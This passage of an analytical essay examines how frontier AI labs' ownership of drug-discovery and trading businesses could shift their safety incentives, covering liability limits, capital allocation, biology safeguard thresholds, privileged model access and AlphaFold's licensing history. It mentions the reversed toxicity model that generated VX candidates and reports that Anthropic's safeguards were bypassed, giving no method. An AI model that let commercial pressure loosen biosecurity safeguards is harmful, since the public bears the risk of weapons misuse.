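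At first sight, Anthropic's history fits the franchise-value theory badly. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the company removed its commitment to pause from its safety policy on 24 February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. On Keeley's reasoning, a company with so much to lose should have become more careful. Jared Kaplan's explanation was that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the rule, a fast rival raises g_M, because the company loses more sales by waiting, and lowers p, because the rival may cause the accident anyway. These changes could easily outweigh a rise in V_M. Nine months later, when it was worth far more, Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for its rivals, so this one company's record doesn't strongly support either view.

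### When the damage exceeds what the lab owns

The rule leaves out the people an accident would hurt, and a lab can't pay them more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a company in this position takes too little care, because it treats a loss larger than its assets as if it were only as large as them.

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage, and $0.8 billion of extra testing would cut its probability from 3% to 1%. The testing would prevent $2 billion of expected damage, more than it costs. But a lab with $30 billion of assets can't lose more than that, even if it is liable for all the harm it causes. The testing would reduce its expected loss by only $0.6 billion, so it wouldn't do the testing. If the lab also owned a $20 billion drug business, the testing would reduce its expected loss by $1 billion, and it would do the testing.

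Shavell found that a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it was careless, works better for companies with limited assets. In the example, proper testing would free the smaller lab from all liability, removing a 3% chance of losing $30 billion. That is an expected loss of $0.9 billion, so the lab would pay for the tests even without owning a drug business.

Shavell's work therefore gives an argument for integration, since a bigger company has more to lose in court. How much more depends on where the drug business sits in the corporate group:

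- If the lab owns the drug company directly, its shares in that company are among the assets that the lab's victims can claim. A separate brand protects the drug company's reputation but not those shares.
- If a parent company owns the two side by side, a claim against the lab normally can't reach the drug company. Alphabet has an arrangement of this kind, since it owns Isomorphic Labs separately from Google, which contains Google DeepMind.
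- If the drug company runs the model and causes the harm, limited liability normally means that the lab loses only its investment, unless the victims can show that the lab itself was at fault.

Companies seem to organise themselves to avoid liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that this motive increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. They studied hazards such as exposure to carcinogens, which may cause illness decades later, after a small firm has paid out its profits and closed.

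Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies better protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions from those subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because the companies spent less on pollution-control equipment rather than because they produced more.

An AI lab couldn't easily limit its liability for its most dangerous work by moving it to a company with few assets, because training a frontier model takes billions of dollars of equipment. It could more easily move a dangerous use of the model. For example, a thinly funded subsidiary could run an automated virology laboratory and have little money to compensate victims if a virus escaped. A royalty agreement with an independent laboratory would protect the AI lab in much the same way, so the danger comes from using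 a separate company, whether or not the AI lab owns it.

Insurance could help, since an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to demand precautions. But Shavell noted that companies with few assets have little reason to insure against losses they would never have to pay. The largest AI accidents may also be uninsurable. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic one. Governments sometimes take on such losses, most often in defence. If an accident did $1 trillion of damage, even the lab with both businesses, worth $50 billion together, could pay for only 5% of it, so buying a drug company would make little difference.

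### Whether separate companies would go more slowly

AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that integration matters for another reason, which is that it removes people who could object. If competing AI companies merged, they would have less reason to race. If one company controlled every stage of making AI, however, nobody else could slow it down. The essay imagines five companies, each the only one of its kind:

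1. One makes the chips.
2. Another maintains the operating systems.
3. Another collects training data.
4. Another trains the base model.
5. The last fine-tunes it.

Any of the five companies could become alarmed and make progress harder for the rest, which would have no other supplier. If each had an independent 20% chance of objecting to a dangerous project, the chance that at least one would object would be 67%, compared with 20% if a single company made all the decisions.

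This argument applies only weakly to a lab that buys a drug company. The stages AI Impacts has in mind produce the model, and a drug company only uses it. After the purchase, the companies that supply the lab's chips and data are as independent as before. The lab has lost only a customer that might have complained, and such a customer has little power over the lab unless it provides a large share of the lab's income. Most stages also have several competing suppliers, so a lab could often replace one that objected.

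SpaceX comes closer to what AI Impacts describes. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended listing document, the group owns the data centres that train Grok, feeds posts from its social network X to the model, and plans to make chips with Tesla and Intel. SpaceX believes that "control of the physical stack" will decide the future of AI, although it depends on outside suppliers for key components.

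Independent suppliers may not use their power to slow a lab down. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. The board reinstated Altman within days. The dispute wasn't clearly about safety, but it shows that a powerful supplier may side with the people who want to keep building.

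The best reply to AI Impacts is that a downstream business could give a lab the money to wait. Suppose a delay would cost a lab $2 billion in sales and create a 10% chance of running out of cash, which would destroy its $30 billion model business. Going early is then worth $5 billion to the lab ($2 billion plus 10% of $30 billion), and it will accept an accident risk of up to 16.7%. If profits from a trading business removed the danger of running out of cash, the limit would fall back to 6.7%, not counting the trading business's own gains or losses. On these figures, financial security reduces risk appetite more than the extra franchise value in the earlier table did.

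### Where the money goes

*A Pure Financial Rationale for the Conglomerate Merger* (Lewellen, 1971) explains how combining businesses provides this kind of security. Suppose two companies each have a 10% chance of being unable to pay their lenders in a given year. If their bad years are unrelated, and either one's good year can cover the other's losses, the merged company has only a 1% chance of failing to pay.

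But if a drug company relies on the lab's model and the model turns out to be badly flawed, both businesses will suffer at once. A rocket business would protect the lab better than drug discovery, because its rockets would still fly if the model failed. Lewellen's main point was that lenders would lend more to the safer merged company, but a lab that borrowed up to the new limit to buy computing power might end up just as short of money as before.

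Whether spare money makes a lab more patient depends on who controls it. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, described how a company's headquarters can pick winners by moving money from the division that earned it to one with better prospects. If the chief executive thinks training the next model is the best investment, the drug unit's profits will pay for faster training.

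SpaceX seems to be using profits from its other businesses to spend heavily on AI rather than to develop it more patiently. In the first quarter of 2026, its connectivity division, mainly Starlink, made an operating profit of $1.2 billion, while its newly acquired AI division lost $2.5 billion. The AI division accounted for $7.7 billion of the group's $10.1 billion of capital spending that quarter, already about 60% of the division's capital spending for all of 2025. SpaceX describes Grok as having "one of the fastest iteration cycles in the industry". But SpaceX also borrows heavily and was about to sell shares, so Starlink's profits paid for only part of this spending, and xAI might have spent as much under other owners.

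Anthropic has raised enough money to delay training without owning a profitable downstream business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each, or roughly $79 billion before fees. It announced its training delay 12 days later. Investors had in effect provided the financial reserve that a poorer lab might get from a trading desk or a drug company.

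Anthropic's computing commitments are more than four times its cash and the share sale combined, although the payments fall due over several years. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that these commitments had reached $895.4 billion by the amended filing, up from $637 billion in the October version. Drug programmes will earn money too late to help much with those payments.

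When businesses share money, a shortage in one can reduce funding for the others. Lamont (1997) found in *Cash Flow and Investment* that after the oil price fell by half in 1986, oil companies also cut investment in their non-oil businesses, especially those they had been subsidising. A lab whose model sales collapsed might cut its drug unit's budget in the same way, and safety testing would be easy to cut because it brings in no revenue.

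Internal politics can also misdirect a company's money. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), Scharfstein and Stein modelled managers who can spend their time either running their divisions or lobbying for better treatment. Managers of weak divisions lobby more, because they give up less by neglecting their real work. Headquarters placates them with bigger budgets, which cost the chief executive less than raising their pay. Something similar could happen with access to AI models. The head of a struggling drug unit might press hardest for an unreleased model or a looser safeguard, and the chief executive might prefer granting the request to paying a bonus. This extends the theory to a case it wasn't designed for, and there is no evidence from AI labs on it yet.

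### What labs told investors in 2026

SpaceX and Anthropic both published listing documents in 2026. These long documents need careful reading. Satter and colleagues point out that securities law requires companies to disclose risks, that disclosure helps protect them from later lawsuits, and that a company may not expect every risk it lists to happen.

The law requires companies to disclose what could go wrong for shareholders, so the documents cover V_M and V_D in detail, but companies have little reason to include harm to anybody else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticises Anthropic for discussing catastrophes, lost jobs and rogue agents as risks to itself. The company even lists its own candour as a risk, because opponents could use its public statements about AI's dangers against it in court. Chakravorti proposes that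 Anthropic publish a separate statement of the risks the public faces, including, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the authority to overrule it.

Anthropic conceded, in a passage that Turner quotes, that guarding against AI's harms to others is "to some degree in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit ...". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company also warned that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had already bypassed some of them.

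Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing as saying that the company would not slow down for safety unless the rest of the industry did too, apart from letting in outside evaluators. He thought the filing understated how much the company would sacrifice for safety. The delay Anthropic announced a month later went further than his reading suggested. Either the company changed its mind, or it had described itself to investors as more ordinary than it was. SpaceX's summary of its main risks includes delays to its Starship rocket and to its launch and communications licences, but no delay to an AI model for safety.

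SpaceX and Anthropic both presented new businesses mainly as opportunities. SpaceX lists "vertically integrate all the way to the end customer" among its core principles. Anthropic told investors that it had begun making biological discoveries with Claude, including a molecular machine that might become a gene-editing tool.

The documents also show who will make these decisions, which matters because the rule assumes a company that seeks only to maximise its own value. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, while the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Elon Musk controls the election of SpaceX's board. He also holds about 302 million restricted shares that vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and builds data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Another billion shares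 depend on market value and a Martian colony of at least a million people. SpaceX mentions no safety condition for either award.

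## Pharma: labs that develop medicines with the models they must also restrict

Drug discovery is the clearest case so far of frontier labs owning businesses that use their models. It also makes safety harder, because a lab's own biologists want many of the capabilities that its safeguards block outsiders from using.

### What the labs own

| Business | Owner | Start and price | Stage in late 2026 |
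|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Bio | Anthropic | Bought April 2026, reportedly for about $400m in stock | Absorbed into Anthropic, where it helps build tools |
| In-house drug programmes | Anthropic | Announced June 2026 | Preclinical (before any test in people) |
| Mithril Medicine | Anthropic | Bought July 2026, price undisclosed | Tested in mice |
| Wet laboratory | Anthropic | Confirmed September 2026 | Running physical experiments |
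| Isomorphic Labs | Alphabet | Founded 2021 | First human trial delayed to the end of 2026 |
| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI | Launched April 2026 | A model for drug companies to use |

Coefficient Bio was eight months old and, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*, had fewer than ten employees, so the reported $400 million price comes to more than $40 million per employee. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* describes the start-up's expertise as running biotech programmes, which means choosing targets, deciding what kind of molecule to make and planning a portfolio.

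Mithril was even smaller. 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) reports that its only full-time employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger, who used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. Mithril was working on two inherited diseases in which muscle cells lose their attachment to the surrounding tissue. Its treatment is an antibody that binds to both and connects them.

In mice with one of the diseases, the highest dose roughly doubled grip strength. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the study, compared with one in the highest-dose group. If that group also had eight mice, a useless drug would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven, so the deaths alone are weak evidence that the drug works. The strength results are better evidence, though many treatments that work in mice fail in people. A human trial could begin in late 2028 at the earliest, according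 to 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*.

The purpose of the wet lab is less clear. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, comparing the company's mix of in-house and outsourced experiments to that of a typical biotech company. A spokesperson then said the lab was not specifically for drug discovery and declined to elaborate.

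OpenAI's ventures in the field, Orchestra Bio and the GPT-Rosalind models, supply tools to drug companies rather than develop drugs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Takes on Google With New AI Model Aimed at Drug Discovery* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among GPT-Rosalind's first users. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes a later version aimed at medicinal chemistry and genomics for large companies. OpenAI is a useful comparison because it sells to the same industry but has no medicines of its own to protect.

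Isomorphic Labs is the oldest of these businesses and the closest to patients. It raised its first outside money in 2025, in a $600 million round led by Thrive Capital (Nolan, 2025). Its president, Colin Murdoch, was also Google DeepMind's chief business officer, and Demis Hassabis runs both companies. The same people therefore represent both the developer and a potential user whenever the lab decides who gets access to a model.

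None of these businesses yet earns enough for its profits to sway a lab. Coefficient's reported price is about 0.5% of what Anthropic raised by selling shares in November. But Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that life sciences was already one of Anthropic's biggest areas by headcount and resources, so the scientists in that area may have more influence than you would expect from their revenue.

### Why designing a medicine resembles designing a weapon

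Many medicines work by attaching to a protein and blocking or activating it. Finding a molecule that attaches, called a binder, has traditionally taken a specialist weeks or months for each protein. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an attempt to have Claude find binders almost on its own.

Anthropic gave two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, a long set of instructions, internet access and a large budget of computing time. The models chose where on each target the designed proteins should attach, ran publicly available protein-design programs, and selected 30 designs per target. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and the models succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets. On one target, the protein RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of those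 entered in an earlier competition.

The design programs were already public, so Claude contributed expertise, which many people who might want to build a biological weapon lack. In the same post, Anthropic warns that such abilities could help bad actors do dangerous research, and says that protein design remained unavailable to general users of Fable 5, its most capable public model. One of the targets was a surface protein of the Nipah virus, which kills a large share of the people it infects. A binder for that protein might become a treatment, but a cautious filter would stop a request to study how the virus attaches to human cells.

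Toxicology has the same problem. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues, several of whom worked at a small drug company, reported reversing a program the company used to steer its molecules away from toxicity. Within six hours the program generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The experiment didn't require a frontier model or a drug company owned by an AI lab. But it complicates the earlier argument that an owner has more reason to fix a model that misjudges toxicity, because toxicology is among the subjects Anthropic has blocked in its public model.

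### Where to set the safeguards

Labs decide how strictly to guard a model partly by testing whether it has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their policies call for stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Such decisions rest on uncertain evidence, and if stronger safeguards would delay a lab's drug unit or limit its access to the model, the lab has more reason to decide that the evidence is too weak to require them.

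Labs also need biologists to judge these tests, and a lab with a drug unit will find many of its best biologists there. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that the life-science team is "always balancing" better models for medicine against careful deployment. People who understand both sides are valuable, but they also have a programme to deliver. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's drug work has influenced a threshold.

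After setting the threshold, the lab has to decide how strict its filter should be. Suppose the filter estimates a probability q that a request is harmful. The lab gains b from answering a harmless request and itself loses h from answering a harmful one. If it considers only its own interests, it answers when

(1 − q)b > qh, or q < b/(b + h).

Suppose, using invented figures, that h is $1 million. If a request from a customer paying the standard usage rate brings in $10, the lab refuses it when the chance of harm is more than about 1 in 100,000. If the same request is worth $1,000 to the lab's own drug unit, the lab will tolerate a chance of about 1 in 1,000. If it is worth $1,000 to a partner that shares half of its gain with the lab, the limit is about 1 in 2,000. As in the earlier safeguard example, a generous royalty creates much of the pressure that ownership does. The lab may also be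 right to assign a lower q to requests from its own scientists, because it can supervise them.

Owning a drug unit affects a lab's public safety filter differently depending on whether the unit has to use it. If the unit uses the same filter as everyone else, its complaints push the lab to loosen the filter for everyone. If the unit has a version of the model without the filter, needless refusals don't affect its work and may slow its competitors, so the lab has less reason to fix them. The lab could then end up with a public model that is stricter than necessary and an internal one that is too loose.

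In August 2026 Anthropic loosened the public filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Owning a drug business does not explain this change well, because Anthropic's own scientists were already using Mythos for protein design. Outside customers had more to gain, and a lab with no drug programmes would have wanted to keep those customers too.

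### Who gets the less restricted model

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, it said it was experimenting with the model to speed up drug design. In a post on protein design on 18 August, it said that life-science research was still blocked in its most capable model and that an access programme for scientists was one of its highest priorities. For at least those ten weeks, Anthropic's staff could do life-science work with its strongest model that ordinary customers could not.

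Mythos Preview's advantage in protein design may have been small. Under the same conditions, 26.7% of its designs bound to their targets, compared with 22.6% of Opus 4.8's. That is a capability gap (Besanson's τ) of about 0.15, well below the 0.25 to 0.40 that Besanson gave for cybersecurity. Each model submitted roughly 400 designs, so a gap of that size could be due to chance. Opus 4.8 also succeeded where Mythos Preview failed on TNFα, the inflammation protein that the blockbuster drug Humira blocks. A drug company left with only the Opus models would have lost less than the models' gap in general ability suggests.

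Anthropic has since opened its Life Sciences Verification Program. According to 龙, organisations that Anthropic trusts can use its most powerful models under looser restrictions for legitimate biological research. An independent drug company that passes verification can therefore get access close to what Anthropic's own scientists had in the summer.

Anthropic has not disclosed whether its drug team works under the same terms. The protein-design post gives the computing budget, the instructions and the approvals that staff granted during the runs, but it mentions no safety review of the team's own project. There may well have been one. To compare the team fairly with verified companies, outsiders would need to know whether it applies to the programme like anyone else, whether Anthropic logs and reviews its requests in the same way, and whether it can use models that those companies cannot.

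Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal, general-purpose research model had optimised more than 30 open-source biology programs in under four weeks, making them about four times faster on average. So in September Anthropic was using an internal model to improve tools that drug designers need.

Anthropic then gave the improved code away, which a company trying to hold back rival drug designers would be unlikely to do. It had also published its instructions and experimental data from the protein-design work. These disclosures are valuable, but they cover standard benchmark targets and shared tools. Anthropic was much quieter about its own medicines. It bought Mithril in July but didn't announce the purchase until October, and in September Reuters found it unclear which diseases the company was working on. Verrecchia's theory of disclosure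 predicts this pattern, and most biotech companies behave the same way.

The free code also complicates the safety case for blocking protein design, because it speeds up the design programs for everyone. Anthropic's August post describes the risk as a model that can run those programs without an expert. Releasing the code makes more sense if that is the danger than if the programs themselves are dangerous.

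OpenAI has no medicines of its own to protect, but it also restricted GPT-Rosalind at launch, offering it as a research preview to some business customers. Owning a drug pipeline therefore isn't needed to explain why Anthropic restricted access. GPT-Rosalind had clear beneficial and harmful uses. OpenAI reported that the model's largest improvement over GPT-5.4 on one set of tests was in designing DNA and enzymes for molecular cloning, the copying and joining of genetic material.

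Verification can fail because qualified scientists can be dangerous too. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September the company blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Some outside experts were sceptical of Anthropic's account. If it was right, a university or company address is weak evidence of good intentions, and employment at the lab is only somewhat better. A drug unit with unfiltered access needs monitoring for the same reason customers do.

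### AlphaFold, from open to closed

Alphabet has the longest record of how a lab's release decisions changed after it acquired a commercial interest in medicines. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, is a specialised program rather than a general-purpose model, but DeepMind has released successive versions on very different terms.

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 and its code in July 2021. The trained parameters, without which the code is of little use, could at first be used only for non-commercial work. The same month, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of predicted protein structures, which grew from about 350,000 structures to more than 200 million within a year. Competition may have encouraged this openness, since a group at the University of Washington published a similar program, RoseTTAFold, the same day as AlphaFold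 2.

Alphabet announced Isomorphic Labs that November, to turn this research into medicines. In early 2022, DeepMind changed the licence on AlphaFold 2's parameters to allow commercial use, so any drug company could run the program free of charge. Owning a drug company therefore does not automatically make a lab more secretive.

DeepMind and Isomorphic developed AlphaFold 3 together and published it in *Nature* in May 2024. It can predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which makes it far more useful for designing drugs than its predecessor. The paper outlined the method but included no code. Outside researchers got a website that allowed a few non-commercial predictions a day, with a limited choice of small molecules. Isomorphic could use the full version in its own programmes and its work for Eli Lilly and Novartis.

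DeepMind was open about the commercial reason for the limits. Pushmeet Kohli, who led its science research, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientific access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. In the launch announcement, DeepMind also said it had consulted more than 50 experts on biosecurity and other subjects as part of releasing the model responsibly.

More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter objecting that nobody could check or build on the results without the code. Within days DeepMind promised an academic release within six months, which it delivered in November 2024. Anyone could then read the code, but only academics could request the parameters, and neither was available for commercial use.

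The terms of that release are better evidence of the motive than any statement. A restriction meant to stop misuse would admit people who could show they were trustworthy, including drug companies with good security. These terms excluded every drug company, however careful, and admitted academics worldwide. Safety may have influenced other details, such as the limits on the website, but the choice of who got access followed Isomorphic's commercial interest.

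The advantage did not last, because researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a comparable program that companies could use freely, in the same month as AlphaFold 3's academic release. Isomorphic has since moved to a successor that it keeps in-house. AI Directory reports that the company calls this tool IsoDDE and says it is more accurate than AlphaFold 3. Drug companies can benefit from it only by becoming Isomorphic's partners.

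This history supports the prediction that a lab is less willing to share a model with competitors of a business it owns, with two reservations. The effect appeared only when the model became directly useful for designing drugs, which explains why AlphaFold 2 stayed open. A lab that owned no drug company might also have refused to give AlphaFold 3 away, because it could have sold the model instead. The clearest sign that ownership mattered is that drug companies could not buy a licence, as they would expect to from an ordinary seller.

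Little of this shows whether the public was less safe. Withholding the parameters may have slowed people who wanted to misuse them, but it also slowed outside scientists who might have found errors. It also left Isomorphic and its parent to judge the risks of the model's successor.

### What a drug programme teaches a lab

Anthropic hopes that running its own programmes will teach it how to build better models and tools for the whole industry, The Decoder reports. Real experiments expose a model's failures. In the protein-design tests, none of 90 designs was confirmed to bind to a bacterial protein called MBP, a failure that no written exam would have revealed. In a separate chemistry test, Claude first reported that four peaks had vanished from a measurement, then checked its work and found that only two had.

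But Anthropic learned both things from experiments in which outside laboratories did the physical work, and it didn't need to own a medicine to run them. Its partners have found failures too. BigHat Biosciences, which was using Claude to improve drug molecules, reportedly stopped partway through a ten-week project to reanalyse the raw data and change how it measured success. At Enveda, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found in 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents, plus seven they had missed. A lab can learn a good deal about where its model is reliable through a supply contract or research partnership.

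A lab that owns a drug business can learn more from failures that are expensive and appear late. If Mithril's antibody fails in people because Claude misread the early data, Anthropic will lose the money and can trace the mistake through its own records. A partner might not want to share such records with a supplier. However, Anthropic can't learn this lesson before late 2028, and many generations of models will have come and gone by then. It would also learn about the model's errors but almost nothing about misuse.

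### Neglected diseases and medicines regulators

Anthropic has chosen diseases that drug companies tend to neglect, which weakens the argument that commercial interests could distort its decisions about model access. Few rivals work on these diseases, so Anthropic would gain little by denying them a model. The small number of patients also makes early access worth less, so loosening a safeguard would bring in less profit. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* cites this focus as a reason not to treat Anthropic as a serious threat to drug companies yet.

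Drugs for rare diseases can still be lucrative. Novartis launched Zolgensma, a gene therapy for another muscle-wasting disease of childhood, at $2.1 million per patient in 2019. The methods also apply to other diseases. Kauderer-Abrams hopes AI will speed up the discovery of antibodies that bind to several things at once, the type Mithril is making. Drug companies use these antibodies widely against cancer. A small market also doesn't reduce the other pressure on safeguards, the wish to help sick children sooner. A scientist might argue for an exception more persuasively on those grounds than on financial ones.

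Medicines regulators provide a firmer check because they demand the same evidence from an AI lab as from anyone else. Influence inside the lab cannot get an ineffective antibody through a well-run trial. Noam Solomon, a biotech chief executive quoted by CTech, says that developing a drug costs around $2.7 billion, that more than 90% of clinical trials fail, and that Anthropic's announcement addresses only the first stage of development.

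Drug regulation protects patients, but it comes too late to prevent misuse of the model. A scientist with an unfiltered model does the dangerous part of the work during discovery, years before a regulator sees an application.

Faster discovery may also put pressure on the regulator. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that as AI produces more drug candidates, companies will ask for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes to skip traditional trials altogether. Faster approvals would help a lab that only sells models, since its customers would buy more, but a lab with its own candidates awaiting approval would benefit directly and could cite its model's predictions as a reason to accept less evidence.

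### A supplier that competes with its customers

According to the Reuters story, two people familiar with Anthropic's biology work said the company faced a trust problem, because drug companies that use its models may worry about what it learns from them while it runs its own drug programmes. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* describes a similar wariness towards OpenAI. OpenAI has no drug pipeline, so owning a drug business can't be the whole cause. Customers may also fear that their data will improve a model their competitors also use.

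Anthropic says that it isn't competing with pharmaceutical and biotech companies. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, takes this to mean that Anthropic may license its discoveries to drug companies instead of selling medicines itself. Drug companies that use its models could then license its molecules too. This would ease the conflict with customers that want a molecule, but not with those developing a rival one. Anthropic would also keep a financial interest in each drug's success, as a partner earning royalties does.

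So far the worry has not stopped drug companies from buying. In September, more than two months after Anthropic announced its own programmes, Jensen (2026) reported in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* that Novo Nordisk would use Claude Science. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* quotes the head of research at Genentech, which is using Claude to build automated laboratories. Drug companies can also use GPT-Rosalind and open programs such as Boltz-1, so a lab would gain little by refusing to sell to them.

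Anthropic has also appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to its board. Narasimhan can object if Anthropic treats drug makers unfairly, and knows better than most directors what a failed trial costs. But Novartis is only one of many potential customers, and it also works with Isomorphic. Novartis's competitors may wonder whether Anthropic would give their concerns the same attention.

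This distrust may harm safety most by reducing what customers report. A drug company that suspects its supplier of becoming a rival can keep buying the model but withhold its laboratory results, including those that show where the model was wrong. Bristol Myers Squibb has let Claude analyse the company's trial data and plans to expand the work in 2027. If other companies refuse to give that much access, Anthropic will have to learn about its models' mistakes mainly from its own programmes, which so far include two treatments for rare muscle diseases.

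## Finance: the value of keeping a model to oneself

A patent protects a medicine's profits even when rival companies use the same research tools, but a trading strategy depends on predicting prices in ways other traders can't, and it earns less as they learn to do the same. A lab that traded for itself would therefore have a stronger commercial reason to keep a model private than a lab that developed drugs.

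### What labs own in finance

By December 2026 no frontier lab had disclosed owning a trading firm. Alphabet has venture funds such as GV, but these buy long-term stakes in young companies. Safe Superintelligence, the lab that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, is rumoured to trade with its own models, but nobody has published evidence for this. At its launch, the company said that safe superintelligence was its entire product plan (Hetzner, 2024), but a lab that traded only to pay for its research could say the same.

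Labs mostly sell to traders. 金融界's *千亿美元级对冲基金入局AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the hedge fund Millennium are developing an AI risk analyst to assist Millennium's human risk managers. The $15 billion fund ExodusPoint is building Claude into its research platform, and Man Group also works with Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *ExodusPoint partners with Anthropic*. Neither report mentions Anthropic taking a share of trading profits.

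OpenAI has bought two personal-finance companies, apparently to hire their staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Hiro, an AI personal finance startup* reports that all of Hiro's roughly ten employees joined OpenAI, while Hiro shut down its product and deleted its users' data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Buys Personal Finance Platform Hiro* says that OpenAI had bought the app Roi the year before, and that Roi's chief executive joined OpenAI.

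The joint ventures with investment firms aren't investment businesses either. Goldman Sachs (2026) describes its joint venture with Anthropic as a services firm that will install Claude, mainly in mid-sized companies. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) describes a similar OpenAI venture, The Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion from TPG, Brookfield, Advent, Bain and others. The ventures matter here mainly because their engineers will work inside hundreds of companies and may see plans and accounts valuable to a trader.

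Some trading firms are becoming more like AI labs. Jane Street recently bought $6 billion of computing power, and Hudson River Trading trains its models in a data centre inside a Norwegian mountain, according to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*. Hedgeweek's *The blurring lines between hedge funds and AI labs* reports that Millennium is planning a research lab likely to cost $100 million a year.

### Why an edge is worth more to one holder

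Suppose n traders all know that a share is worth 1 more than its price. Their buying pushes the price up, so if they buy a total of Q, they earn 1 − Q on each unit. Each trader decides how much to buy, taking the others' purchases as given. The best amount for each is 1/(n + 1), and together they earn

n/(n + 1)²

The total falls as n rises because the traders compete away part of the gain. In the table, a sole holder of the edge would earn $1 billion a year.

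| Holders | Total from the formula | Total in dollars | Each holder earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| 2 | 0.22 | $889m | $444m |
| 10 | 0.08 | $331m | $33m |

If a lab sold the edge to ten funds and took half of their gains, it would receive about $165 million. If it traded alone, it could earn $1 billion before expenses. Some people who follow the labs' finances expect labs to keep strong models in-house for this reason, in trading and perhaps in other industries.

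The size of the drop depends on the market model. In another standard market model, dealers adjust prices because they suspect that some customers know more than they do. Ten holders who trade once then earn a combined total of about 57% of what a sole holder would earn, instead of 33%.

### Why a lab might sell anyway

A lab could license the model to a single fund and get most of the $1 billion without trading. If several funds bid for the licence, the winner might pay nearly everything it expected to earn. The lab would then have as much reason to withhold the model from everyone else as if it owned the fund.

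As with drug companies, a lab would struggle to make a promise of exclusive access believable. Selling a second licence would cut the first fund's profit to $444 million and earn the second fund the same amount, so a fund that feared a second sale would offer no more than $444 million. A lab with its own trading desk would not sell a licence to another fund, because the sale would cut the desk's profit by $556 million and bring in at most $444 million. But a contract with a large penalty for selling a second licence, and an auditor to enforce it, could solve the problem without the lab buying a finance business.

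It is also unclear how much of an edge a general-purpose model provides. Levine (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Pick the Stocks*, distinguishes training a model on historical prices, as quantitative hedge funds do, from asking a chatbot which shares will rise. Blockworks reports that Jane Street and Hudson River Trading build their own models because general ones, even Mythos, can't turn years of market data into a useful price forecast. Some of Jane Street's strategies must respond in under 100 nanoseconds, and an advanced language model may be a million times slower. Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading says such models can predict prices a minute ahead, but too slowly to make money from the predictions.

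A frontier model should help more with slower work, such as reading company reports or looking for new strategies. Labs already employ former traders and could hire more, but Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading hires former D.E. Shaw researcher from OpenAI* shows that trading firms also recruit from labs. Market data would be harder to obtain, since Jane Street's largest datasets are petabytes in size.

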